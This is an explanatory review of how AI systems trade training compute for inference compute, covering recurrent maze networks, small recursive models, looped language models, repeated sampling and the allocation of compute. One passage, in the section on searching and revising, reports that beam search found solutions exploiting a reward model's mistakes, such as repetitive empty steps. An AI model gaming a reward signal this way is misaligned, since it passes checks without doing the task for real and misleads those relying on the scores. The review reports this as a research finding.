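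Taufeeque and colleagues firmly conclude from their circuit analysis that the DRC plans. They describe it as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, with counterparts of a classical planner's plan, model of the game and value function. This conclusion goes further than the evidence on how the network evaluates routes. Partial routes grow, fail and suppress each other, which meets a loose definition of inner trial, and Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search allows partial plans and rough evaluations. But the network picks whichever route is completed first, which fits badly with a stricter definition that requires the agent to predict how each option would turn out and prefer the better result.

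The researchers also call their account partial. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can change which plan wins, in ways that don't match the best solution. They cannot explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. This matters for the idle steps because much of their benefit comes from preventing the agent from pushing the wrong box first.

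## Mazes and puzzles: networks run for more steps than in training

The Sokoban agent stops improving after a few extra steps. Some maze networks keep improving for hundreds or even thousands of steps, although they ran for at most 30 in training. At least one of them seems to use a method that a person could carry out with a pencil and that doesn't involve trying out routes.

### From small problems to larger ones

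In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks on easy problems and tested them on harder ones. Each network applies the same block of four layers repeatedly, and each pass is an *iteration*. The researchers fixed the number of iterations in training and raised it in the tests.

The experiments used three kinds of problem. In a maze, the network receives a picture and has to mark the path from start to goal with every pixel correct. In a chess puzzle, it has to find the best move. In a *prefix sum*, it receives a string of zeros and ones, and for each position it has to output 1 if the number of ones up to and including that position is odd, or 0 if it is even. For the string 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the answer is 1, 1, 1, 0, 1.

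Networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 25% to 35% of 40-bit strings with 9 to 11 iterations, and more than 90% with more iterations. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes with 20 iterations solved about half of a set of 13×13 mazes, and five more iterations raised this to over 70%. Chess networks trained on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested on higher-rated ones also improved with extra iterations, but only modestly.

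These gains appeared only on problems harder than those in training. On prefix sums and mazes of the training size, the networks were already right more than 97% of the time, and extra iterations made them very slightly less accurate. Making networks deeper without repeating layers didn't help much. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained ordinary networks of up to 528 layers, each layer with its own weights, and the best solved 53% of the 40-bit strings.

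Prefix sums are a useful test case because each string has one correct answer and an obvious way to get it: go along the string and flip the running total at every 1. The networks seem to do something similar, since their outputs settle first at the early positions and only in the final iterations at the last ones. Like long routes in Sokoban, longer strings need more iterations because information moves only one position per layer, and the last output depends on the first bit. The gain curve rises and harder problems need more steps, even though trying out options would make no sense in this task.

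### Too many iterations

Schwarzschild and colleagues took each answer from the iteration at which the network was most confident, because a correct output could become wrong with further iterations. In one of their mazes, the output is correct at the seventh iteration, but a few pixels are wrong by the ninth.

In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) ran such networks well past the number of iterations used in training. Accuracy on 13×13 mazes and 48-bit strings fell sharply, and some networks collapsed entirely. The researchers called this *overthinking* and made two changes to prevent it.

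The original network receives the problem only at the start and has to keep it in memory. Small errors build up over hundreds of iterations until little of the problem is left. Bansal and colleagues therefore feed the problem back in at every iteration, a technique they call *recall*.

Their second change is to the training. They run the network for a random number of iterations n, treat the resulting memory as a new starting point, and train the network to reach the solution within a random number k of further iterations. The total loss is

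$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{progress}}$$

where L_full is the error after a full run of 30 iterations, L_progress is the error after the n + k iterations, and α sets the balance between them. A network trained like this can't rely on knowing which iteration it has reached. It has to learn a step that brings any half-finished solution closer to completion.

The table gives each design's best accuracy and, in brackets, the iteration at which accuracy peaked. All the networks trained with at most 30 iterations, on 32-bit strings, 9×9 mazes or the 600,000 easiest chess puzzles.

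| Network | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 78.8% (32) |
| With progress training | 11.3% (171) | 0% | 82.3% (43) |
| With recall | 96.2% (466) | 82.7% (999) | 82.1% (29) |
| With both | 97.1% (237) | 97.3% (984) | 82.7% (57) |

Recall accounted for most of the difference in accuracy on strings and mazes. In chess, the networks reached similar peak accuracy, but only those with both changes maintained it over many iterations. The others became much less accurate after about 70. These averages exclude networks that failed to learn their training problems, including about half of the chess networks.

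With both changes, the maze networks solved 74 of a hundred 201×201 mazes, and 20 of the 26 failures had only one wrong pixel. One network solved an 801×801 maze in 20,000 iterations, almost 700 times as many as it had ever run in training.

Search compute can't replace every kind of training here. No number of extra iterations helps the original design on a 59×59 maze, because its training didn't produce a step that it could safely repeat. If training does produce such a step, the network can solve larger mazes by running more iterations, without having trained on mazes that size.

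Bansal and colleagues also interfered with running networks. After 50 iterations on one maze, they replaced the network's memory with its memory from a different maze. Networks with both changes still solved all the 13×13 mazes in this test. They also recovered when the researchers erased the memory or moved the goal. These networks keep recomputing the solution from the current problem, much like the Sokoban agent, which returns to a shorter route once researchers stop editing its plan.

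### Filling dead ends

A network could recover from mistakes and work for longer on larger mazes without exploring routes. A much simpler method, *dead-end filling*, behaves the same way and solves a maze by repeating one rule, which *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* gives for networks of this kind. In every round, the method closes each open square that has only one open neighbour, unless that square is the start or the goal.

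In the maze below, # is a wall, S is the start, G is the goal and the dots mark the route between them. Each number marks an open square in a side branch and gives the round in which the rule closes it.

```
#  1  #  #  #
#  2  #  #  #
S  .  .  .  G
#  #  #  4  #
#  1  2  3  1
```

Three squares, one at the top and two at the ends of the bottom row, have only one open neighbour, so the rule closes them in the first round. That leaves two new dead ends, one in each branch, which close in the second round. The square marked 3 is a junction, so it closes only after both of its arms have closed. The square marked 4 closes last, leaving only the route.

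The maze takes four rounds because its longest side branch is four squares deep. In any maze without loops, the number of rounds needed equals the depth of the longest side branch, since each round shortens every remaining branch by one square. Stopping after two rounds would leave two wrong squares in the answer, which would count as a failure. Over many mazes, the share solved after r rounds is the share whose longest branch is at most r squares deep. Plotting this share against r gives a rising gain curve. Larger mazes tend to need more rounds because they tend to have deeper branches.

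Yet the rule decides which squares to close only by counting their open neighbours. The procedure doesn't trace paths from the start, S, propose a route or score anything. S and the goal, G, matter only because the rule never closes them, so it would close the same squares if they swapped places. A closed branch is a rejected option only in a loose sense, because the rule closes it without checking whether it leads to the goal.

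When a maze contains a loop, dead-end filling does not choose between the routes around it. Suppose we open the wall square directly below the first dot. There are now two routes from the first dot to the third, a direct one of two moves and a detour of six along the bottom row. Every square on this loop has at least two open neighbours, so dead-end filling leaves the whole loop open, no matter how many rounds it runs. A solver that compared the two routes would take the shorter one.

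### What the maze network learned

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) used mazes with loops to test the best maze network from Bansal and colleagues. When the mazes were like those in training but larger, the network solved all 100 they tried at each size up to 99×99, using 3,000 iterations.

When the researchers added loops to the mazes, accuracy fell quickly, and running the network beyond 30 iterations didn't change its answers. It failed in the same way as dead-end filling, by leaving the loops in its output. The researchers then ran both the network and a dead-end filling program on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The two gave identical outputs, right or wrong, for 98.8% of the mazes.

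These mistakes are strong behavioural evidence that the network doesn't compare routes. On mazes without loops, comparing routes and filling dead ends would both give the right answer, so correct solutions couldn't show which method the network uses. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a note on work at the research organisation FAR AI, reached the same conclusion by plotting a similar network's output after each iteration on a 33×33 maze. In the plots, the filling spreads back from each dead end to a junction and stops there until all but one of the junction's paths have filled. The note relies on these plots alone, without any edits to the network's activations.

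The network doesn't behave exactly like dead-end filling. In the training mazes, the start was always a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues moved it to squares with several exits, the network's accuracy on 9×9 mazes dropped from 100% to 72%, and more iterations didn't help. Dead-end filling would be unaffected by this change. The recovery experiments also suggest that the network uses a more flexible procedure than the rule above. A procedure that only closed squares could not recover from the memory of a different maze, because that memory would mark some of the needed squares as closed.

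Intermediate outputs can easily mislead readers about how a network solves a problem. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a maze in which the network's output after four iterations contains two routes leading away from one end, only one of which survives. This is consistent with comparing two routes, but also with dead-end filling, which leaves several paths open until it has filled the wrong ones. In their chess example, the network at first gives some confidence to several rook moves and a queen check. This is closer to a list of candidates, though nothing in it shows that the network predicts what each move would lead to.

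Knutson and colleagues tried to fix the failure on loops by training new networks on 9×9 mazes that contained some. Even a tiny proportion of loops greatly improved overall accuracy. However, these networks did worse on larger mazes, and the researchers could not match the networks' behaviour to any known method. *DART* (2026) attributes the general difficulty of learning methods that work on harder problems to a severe imbalance between valid and invalid solutions.

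They also checked the claim by Bansal and colleagues that their networks worked by converging to a *fixed point*, a state that another iteration leaves unchanged. In at least 79 of 100 mazes at every size tested, the network instead ended up alternating between two internal states that both gave the same correct answer. A second network, designed to reach a fixed point, always did so but made more mistakes on large mazes. So whether the internal state settles is a poor indicator of whether the answer is right. Settling still matters in practice, because a program that waits for the state to stop changing would never stop if the network kept alternating.

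### Small recursive models on Sudoku and ARC

The idea returned in 2025 with small models that attracted much more attention. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 27 million parameters and two recurrent parts, one fast and one slow. The fast part updates several times while the slow part stays fixed. Then the slow part updates once, and the fast part starts again using the slow part's new state. After a few cycles, the model produces an answer and a score for whether to stop. If it continues, it runs the whole process again from its current state.

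Training scores the answer after each of these outer loops and adjusts the weights without backpropagating the error through earlier loops. This is similar to Bansal and colleagues' progress training, because each loop has to improve on the state the previous one left.

With about 1,000 training examples per task, the model solved nearly all of a set of extremely hard Sudoku puzzles and 30×30 mazes. It also scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark in which a solver infers from a few examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, then applies it to a new grid. Wang and colleagues say that the model excels at tasks that demand extensive search and backtracking. A conventional program would solve these tasks that way, but a network can solve a maze, which is also a standard search problem, by filling in dead ends.

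In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, measured HRM's score at 32% on a hidden set of tasks and then changed the model one part at a time to see where the score came from. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 percentage points, so the two-speed design contributed little. The outer loop had a much larger effect. Allowing two loops in training instead of one added 13 points, and allowing eight doubled the score.

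Most of this benefit doesn't require extra loops at test time. ARC Prize tested a model trained with up to 16 loops but allowed it only one. It still scored over 15 points more than a model trained with one loop, and allowing more loops in the test added less than that. As with MuZero's tree search, repeated computation helped most by improving the weights during training.

The model must also be trained on the example pairs of every task it will face. It receives a code for the task instead of the examples, so it can't attempt a task whose code it has never seen. When ARC Prize trained the model on only the test tasks' examples, it still scored 31%, compared with the published score, which ARC Prize gives as 41%. Much of the work of finding each rule therefore happens during training, before the model computes its answer.

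Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model replaces the two-part design with a single 7-million-parameter network that repeatedly updates a current answer and a separate working memory. *Less is More* (2025), which won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, reports that the model solved 85.3% of the 30×30 mazes and scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, and that a version without attention solved 87.4% of the hard Sudokus. On ARC-AGI-1, the model reaches most of its final accuracy at the first recursion step and stops improving after a few more. Running it on many altered copies of each task and taking a vote adds about 11 points, but this gain comes from repeated sampling, not from longer computation on one answer.

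Nobody has yet matched either model's ARC performance to a simple procedure, as Knutson and colleagues did for mazes, and doing so would be hard because ARC tasks have so little in common. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) applies activation patching to the larger model on Sudoku and mazes, but for ARC it uses only methods that read activations without changing them.

### Language models with a loop

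A language model can also compute for longer without writing out its reasoning, by repeating some of its layers before it produces each word. Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this kind, Huginn, and randomly varied the number of repetitions during training so that it would work with few or many. Extra repetitions improved its answers, especially on harder tasks such as mathematics problems, while easier tasks stopped benefiting after fewer repetitions.

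As in the maze networks, the gain from running longer depends on how the model was trained. *Solve the Loop* (2026) notes that developers of standard looped language models have to choose the number of loops in advance, and that accuracy drops when the model runs for more loops than in training. For these models, a flat or falling gain curve may only mean that the test used more loops than training did.

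*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that looped language models often reach a steady cycle, in which each layer of the repeated block produces nearly the same result on every loop. Ordinary language models process text in recognisable stages from the first layer to the last, and looped models often go through similar stages in each loop. This looks more like iterative refinement than a series of separate attempts. The models could still be testing different answers internally, because a search would also stop changing once it had found its answer.

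Some researchers have suggested that the loops contain a hidden version of the step-by-step reasoning that other models write out. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), an overview of the field, says the evidence for this is mixed and varies with depth.

In Huginn, different words also settle after different numbers of loops. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) finds that later words can settle before earlier ones, and that a word's position is only weakly related to how long it takes (a correlation of 0.14). The squares of the example maze also settle at different times, from the first round to the fourth, and the slowest is just the one at the base of the deepest dead end. The variation in Huginn therefore doesn't show that the model deliberates longer over difficult words.

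## Language models: trading training for repeated sampling

Extra loops help a looped model only after suitable training, but any language model can answer the same question several times. It picks each word partly at random, so its answers differ, and a later answer may be right even if the first was wrong.

### One success in k attempts

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

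$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of producing at least one right answer in 50 independent attempts. The same calculation applies however the model arrives at its answers. For example, someone who guesses a four-digit code at random, without ruling out earlier guesses, has a 63% chance of hitting it within 10,000 tries.

The formula holds for a single question but can be badly wrong if p is an average over many questions. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had the small model Gemma-2B attempt competitive programming problems up to 10,000 times each. On average, a single attempt succeeded 0.02% of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86% of them. The model solved 7.1%, so most of the problems must have been nearly impossible for it.

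Differences in difficulty between problems also explain how the gains grow with more attempts. A problem that the model has probability p of solving on each attempt usually needs about 1/p attempts, so each tenfold increase in attempts mainly adds problems with success rates up to ten times lower. If difficulties are spread over a wide range, the share of problems with at least one right answer, which Brown and colleagues call *coverage*, rises gradually with the logarithm of the number of attempts. They found roughly this pattern in many of their tests, which covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming.

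They also found that the curves of models from the same family have similar shapes but start at different points. So the smaller of two models in a family needs a fixed multiple of the larger one's attempts to reach the same target, whatever the target is. But this fails when p is practically zero. Eight models from the Pythia family, which had probably seen little code in training, solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

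### Picking out the right answer

Generating more correct answers helps only if something can pick them out, and in some fields a program can. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and a test suite can check each piece of code. In these cases, all of the extra coverage turns into solved problems.

Brown and colleagues tested repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in published software. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43%. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per bug by this model fixed 29.6% for about $11 in total, while single attempts by the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

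The 56% figure includes every fault for which at least one of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's own tests. Developers often have no such tests for a new fault. The tests were also unreliable for 11.3% of the faults, sometimes passing and sometimes failing the same code, but excluding those faults gave similar results.

Without a checker, the usual method is to take a vote and pick the most common answer. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A vote over 51 attempts is then right about 93% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers its accuracy to 7%. In the example with p = 0.05, the 50 attempts contain two or three right answers on average, so a single common wrong answer would win the vote.

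Another method is to train a second model, a *reward model*, to score the answers. Brown and colleagues compared voting, a reward model and both combined on MATH, a set of competition problems. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest gain in accuracy from any of the three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Nearly all the useful gain came from the first hundred attempts, even though later attempts produced correct answers to problems the model had not solved before.

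The coverage figures may include lucky guesses, because only the final answer has to match. Coverage for Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues read 105 successful solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to easier, grade-school problems and found that over 90% were sound. This suggests that few of Llama's correct answers on those problems were lucky guesses, but it is weak evidence about Pythia's answers on MATH.

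Later work confirms that voting can reduce accuracy. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, tested four newer models on seven benchmarks with up to 128 attempts per question. With more attempts, accuracy rose towards 100% on some questions and fell towards zero on others. Average accuracy can still rise because the gains often outweigh the losses. In 79 of 84 combinations of model, benchmark and selection method, questions needed fewer attempts on average than the number that worked best for the whole benchmark, usually less than half as many.

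### Searching, revising and a model 14 times larger

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small model with more search compute could beat a model with about 14 times as many parameters. To make the comparison, they used their formula for how much compute it takes to enlarge a model M-fold. They used Google's PaLM 2-S* as the small model and tested it on 500 problems from MATH, which they sorted into five levels of difficulty by the model's own success rate.

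They tried two ways of using the extra compute. In one, a reward model scored every step of a solution. The simplest version sampled complete solutions and used the scores to choose among them. *Beam search* instead drafted several first steps, kept those with the best scores, drafted next steps for each, and repeated the process until the solutions were complete.

Beam search did better than the simpler method with few samples, but often did worse with many. On easy questions, a larger beam search lowered accuracy because it found solutions that exploited the reward model's mistakes, such as ones that ended in repetitive, empty steps. A version that looked several steps ahead before scoring generally did worst for the same compute. Deeper search usually helps in chess and Go because the rules determine what a move leads to, but here stronger search mostly found more of the reward model's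 errors.

In the other method, revision, Snell and colleagues trained the model to write a new answer after seeing up to four of its earlier ones. Accuracy rose gradually over many revisions, but the model changed about 38% of right answers to wrong ones, so they still needed a vote or a reward model to choose the final answer. With that selection, a chain of revisions did slightly better than the same number of independent attempts.

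Easy questions did best with revisions alone, and harder ones often did best with a mixture of revisions and independent attempts. Snell and colleagues suggest that independent attempts can cover quite different approaches, while revisions improve an answer that is already on the right track. Accuracy rose with the compute budget for both methods.

By choosing the method according to each question's difficulty, Snell and colleagues matched or nearly matched ordinary sampling while using a quarter of the compute. But they estimated difficulty from 2,048 attempts per question and didn't count the compute for those attempts, so a user couldn't simply expect the same reduction.

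The comparison with the larger model covered three amounts of use, in which the text processed was 0.16, 0.79 or 22 times the amount processed in pretraining. By the paper's formula, the small model could then use about 258, 63 or 16 times the compute it needs for a single answer, while a single answer from the large model takes 14 times as much compute as one from the small model. The small model generally did better on easy questions and many of medium difficulty, or with little use, while the larger model was usually the better use of compute on hard questions or with heavy use.

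These results give a rough exchange rate for the easy questions. At the middle level of use, the small model replaced 1.15 orders of magnitude of training compute (a factor of 14) with at most 0.65 orders more inference compute than the large model used (63 against 14), or less than 0.6 orders of inference per order of training. On the hardest fifth of the questions, no method made much progress at any budget, so extra inference could replace hardly any training. A single rate for a language model is therefore an average over questions with very different rates.

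The result has held up for easier problems and newer models. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, and that a 3-billion-parameter model also beat the 405-billion-parameter model on the harder 2024 AIME competition problems. The best search method again depended on the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the question.

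Waiting time matters to users as well as compute. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that one longer chain of reasoning needed fewer tokens than a vote among many answers to reach the same accuracy. But the vote could reach that accuracy up to 1.6 times faster, because a computer can generate many answers at once.

### Rates for different techniques

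Villalobos and Atkinson compared several ways of trading the two kinds of compute in 2023, before the first reasoning models appeared. For each technique, they estimated the *span*, the range over which the trade is worthwhile. They ended this range where saving one order of magnitude of either kind requires six more orders of magnitude of the other. The last column of the table is the ratio of their two spans.

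| Technique | Span in training (orders) | Span in inference (orders) | Inference per order of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more training data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Pruning (removing unimportant weights) | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Tree search in Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Sampling, costly checking | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The first two techniques save inference compute by adding training compute, and sampling does the reverse. As a rule of thumb for most language tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that increasing inference compute by one to two orders of magnitude can save about one order of magnitude in training compute. For tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or break down into easier parts, they expected an increase of two to three orders of magnitude to save about two.

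The two sampling rows differ because of the selection problem. Both use data from AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming. More samples keep helping if AlphaCode may submit every program it writes. If it may submit only ten, it has to filter them first, and the filter's mistakes eventually cancel the benefit of further samples. With this limit, the span is about one order of magnitude of training compute, regardless of model size.

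The figure of six orders of magnitude is the least certain in the table. Villalobos and Atkinson got it by extending a curve over twice the range of their data, and they say they have low confidence in it. On an easier mathematics benchmark, more samples stopped helping even with a perfect checker.

Combining techniques gives a longer span only if they work in different ways. Tree search and sampling, for example, both run the network more often, so using both would probably add little. Villalobos and Atkinson expect combinations to save two to three orders of magnitude at most, unless checking answers takes little compute. They couldn't measure the span for written reasoning because they found little data on how its benefit changes with length.

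### A newer estimate from GPQA Diamond

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, have since supplied some of that data. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) collects public test results and groups the models by estimated training compute. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it as a fellow of the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but the analysis is his own and not the institute's official position. MIRI has proposed an international cap on training compute, which would be less effective if developers could make up for the missing training with inference.

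On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations reached 70% using 111,300 tokens. Models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million tokens. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, which is 1.2 orders. Both figures fall within the one to two orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson expected.

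But these are ratios of tokens, and a token takes less compute in a smaller model. If developers scale models and training data in equal proportion, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters (1/√10). Generating 14.4 times as many tokens then takes only about 4.5 times as much compute, a rate of 0.66 orders of magnitude. If the two groups of models were the same size and differed only in training data, the rate would be 1.2. The gap between these two rates is as large as the differences between most published rates.

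Parameter counts can also be misleading, because some models use only part of their network for each token. Ruiloba Portilla compares two such models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took about nine times as much training compute but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token, so token counts are a fair guide to their relative inference compute. The larger model gained about five times as much from a given proportional increase in tokens on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench.

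He suggests that larger models benefit more on harder tasks, which would agree with what Snell and colleagues found on MATH. The GPQA figure is much weaker evidence than Jones's rate for Hex. Jones varied training and search in agents of one design, whereas the models in the two GPQA groups may also differ in training method and age. In addition, developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute.

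### The cheapest split

The exchange rate determines how a developer should divide compute between training and use. Let T be the compute for training and I the compute for all the questions the model will answer in its lifetime. If one order of magnitude of training replaces r orders of inference, then the combinations that give the same performance satisfy

$$I = \frac{K}{T^{\,r}}$$

where K depends on the performance required and the number of questions. The total cost is T + K/Tʳ. It is lowest where a little more training costs exactly as much as it saves in inference, which means setting the derivative to zero:

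$$1-\frac{rK}{T^{\,r+1}} = 1-\frac{rI}{T} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad I=\frac{T}{r}$$

Lifetime inference compute should therefore equal training compute divided by r. The table applies this to the rates above. In the GPQA row, the smaller model has a third of the parameters.

| Source of the rate | r | Inference for each unit of training | Training's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, corrected for size | 0.66 | 1.5 | 40% |
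| Equal exchange | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Hex | 1.18 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Sampling, costly checking | 1.45 | 0.69 | 59% |
| Sampling, cheap checking | 2 | 0.5 | 67% |

The number of questions the model will answer changes the best amounts of training and inference compute, but not the best ratio between them. At r = 1, a hundred times as many questions make K a hundred times larger. The best allocation then uses ten times as much compute for training and ten times as much for inference in total, so each question gets a tenth as much inference compute as before.

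Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives the same rule and takes r to be about 1. In its example, a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. Ten times more training would cut inference to 10 units, reducing the total from 101 to 20 with no loss of performance. Under the rule, training and inference compute stay within a factor of ten of each other as long as r is between 0.1 and 10.

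Epoch AI compares this with a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training a model at the time took on the order of 10 trillion tokens, each requiring about three times as much compute as a generated token, so training a model used roughly as much compute as a year of generation. That fits the rule, but the estimate ignores differences in size between the models OpenAI was running, and one rough match is little evidence that developers follow the rule.

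The rule assumes that the developer can still trade one kind of compute for the other. Once every technique has reached the limit of its span, more training no longer reduces the compute needed for inference, and inference may make up most of the total whatever the developer plans. Developers also have to decide how much to train a model before they know how many people will use it.

### Small models, many samples

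The split determines how much compute goes into training, but not how large a model to train with it. For a model that gives a single response, the standard guide since 2022 has been the *Chinchilla* rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best choice changes if the model will attempt each question many times. A smaller model is weaker, but it can make more attempts for the same compute. Training it on far more text than the rule recommends, known as *overtraining*, makes up for part of the weakness.

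Roberts and colleagues fitted formulas for this trade-off to 106 small models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They fixed the compute for training and for answering separately, so a model half the size got twice as many attempts. The best choice shifted strongly towards small, overtrained models.

One test was LAMBADA, in which a model supplies the last word of a passage. A 37-million-parameter model gave at least one right answer for 49.9% of the passages, compared with 27.3% for a 455-million-parameter model with the same training compute. Based on their compute budgets, the small model trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and got 27 attempts per passage, while the large one trained on about 21 and got two. An overtrained model also did best on the other seven tasks, though the scores were sometimes very low (0.14% against 0.07% on one set of science questions). The advantage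 was slightly smaller after further training on particular tasks.

All these scores count a question as solved if any attempt is right, so they assume a perfect checker. When the task is to fill in a passage's missing word, a checker would already need the answer. The finding therefore applies most directly to tasks such as programming and formal proof, and the advantage could be much smaller if the final answer were chosen by a vote among the attempts. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so applying the finding to the models that people use is also a long extrapolation.

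Developers already overtrain their models. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 290 per parameter. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the Chinchilla-optimal size. But a smaller model takes less compute to run even if it answers only once, so this trend isn't evidence that developers are planning for repeated sampling.

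### How lasting is the cost?

Ord (2025) argues in *How well does RL scale?* that recent progress has depended heavily on compute that developers must pay for every time a model is used. Developers train reasoning models by *reinforcement learning* (RL), which rewards correct answers. In his example, RL added only about 1% to the cost of training, but most of the improvement came from letting the model write chains of thought about 30 times longer, which made each answer cost about 30 times as much.

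He argues that more RL would be a poor substitute for more inference. In a preprint of the argument, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more RL compute. That is four orders of magnitude of training compute for two of inference compute, or r = 0.5 if RL is the only training that can still grow. Developers could increase RL enormously at first because it started from such a low base, but he expects further increases of this size to become impractical soon. Most later gains from reasoning models would then need longer and longer answers.

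Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer answers are often a more efficient investment than more RL, and that their cost can be significant. Its main objection is that the cost of reaching any given level falls quickly, by very roughly five to ten times a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold per year, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

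Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000. Ord took it mainly from two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. In these charts, 100 times more inference raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, and 100 times more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The charts have few points and no numbers on their compute axes. RL methods have also probably improved since then. In one comparison at a much smaller scale, a better method more than doubled the gain from extra compute. The direction of Ord's result is more certain than its size, because he found broadly the same pattern in later OpenAI models.

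How fast costs fall is just as uncertain. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 a year. A weighted average gives a factor of 27 without one extreme case and 32,000 with it. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, because small models that learned from larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

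*Distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, is one of the main reasons that reaching a given level of ability takes less inference compute over time. The larger model writes out its reasoning at length, and the smaller one trains on the result. The developer generates this long reasoning once, for training, much as AlphaZero's network learns from its own searches. Later training can therefore replace some of the inference compute that a given level of ability first requires.

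Ord's argument, though, is mostly about the newest abilities, for which nobody has yet trained a cheaper model. If each advance needs longer answers than the last, people who always want the strongest model could keep paying more per answer, even as last year's performance gets cheaper. Epoch AI's figures are good evidence that the extra cost is temporary for a fixed task, but they don't show that it will shrink for the strongest models.

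## Language models: accuracy and the length of reasoning

A reasoning model uses its search compute to write one long chain of reasoning instead of many separate answers, so its gain curve plots accuracy against the length of that reasoning. Researchers have measured the effect of length by comparing long answers with short ones and by making a model write more. The two methods gave opposite results in at least one model.

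### How a model comes to write at length

A reasoning model writes its reasoning first, then a marker that ends it, then its answer. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so long reasoning becomes more common if it leads to correct answers more often. OpenAI reports in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when the current one fails.

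A model can also learn to reason at length by imitation. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with solutions worked out by Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 50%. Only about 54% of the training solutions reached the right answer, so the model can't have gained much from the answers. Muennighoff and colleagues think the model could already reason and the examples only brought out that ability.

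Users of commercial models usually choose an effort level, such as low, medium or high, and some models accept a maximum number of tokens. Neither setting fixes the reasoning's length exactly. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) found only a modest correlation between requested and actual length. The s1 model couldn't count its own tokens. When its prompt limited the number of steps instead, it varied their length, and the total hardly changed.

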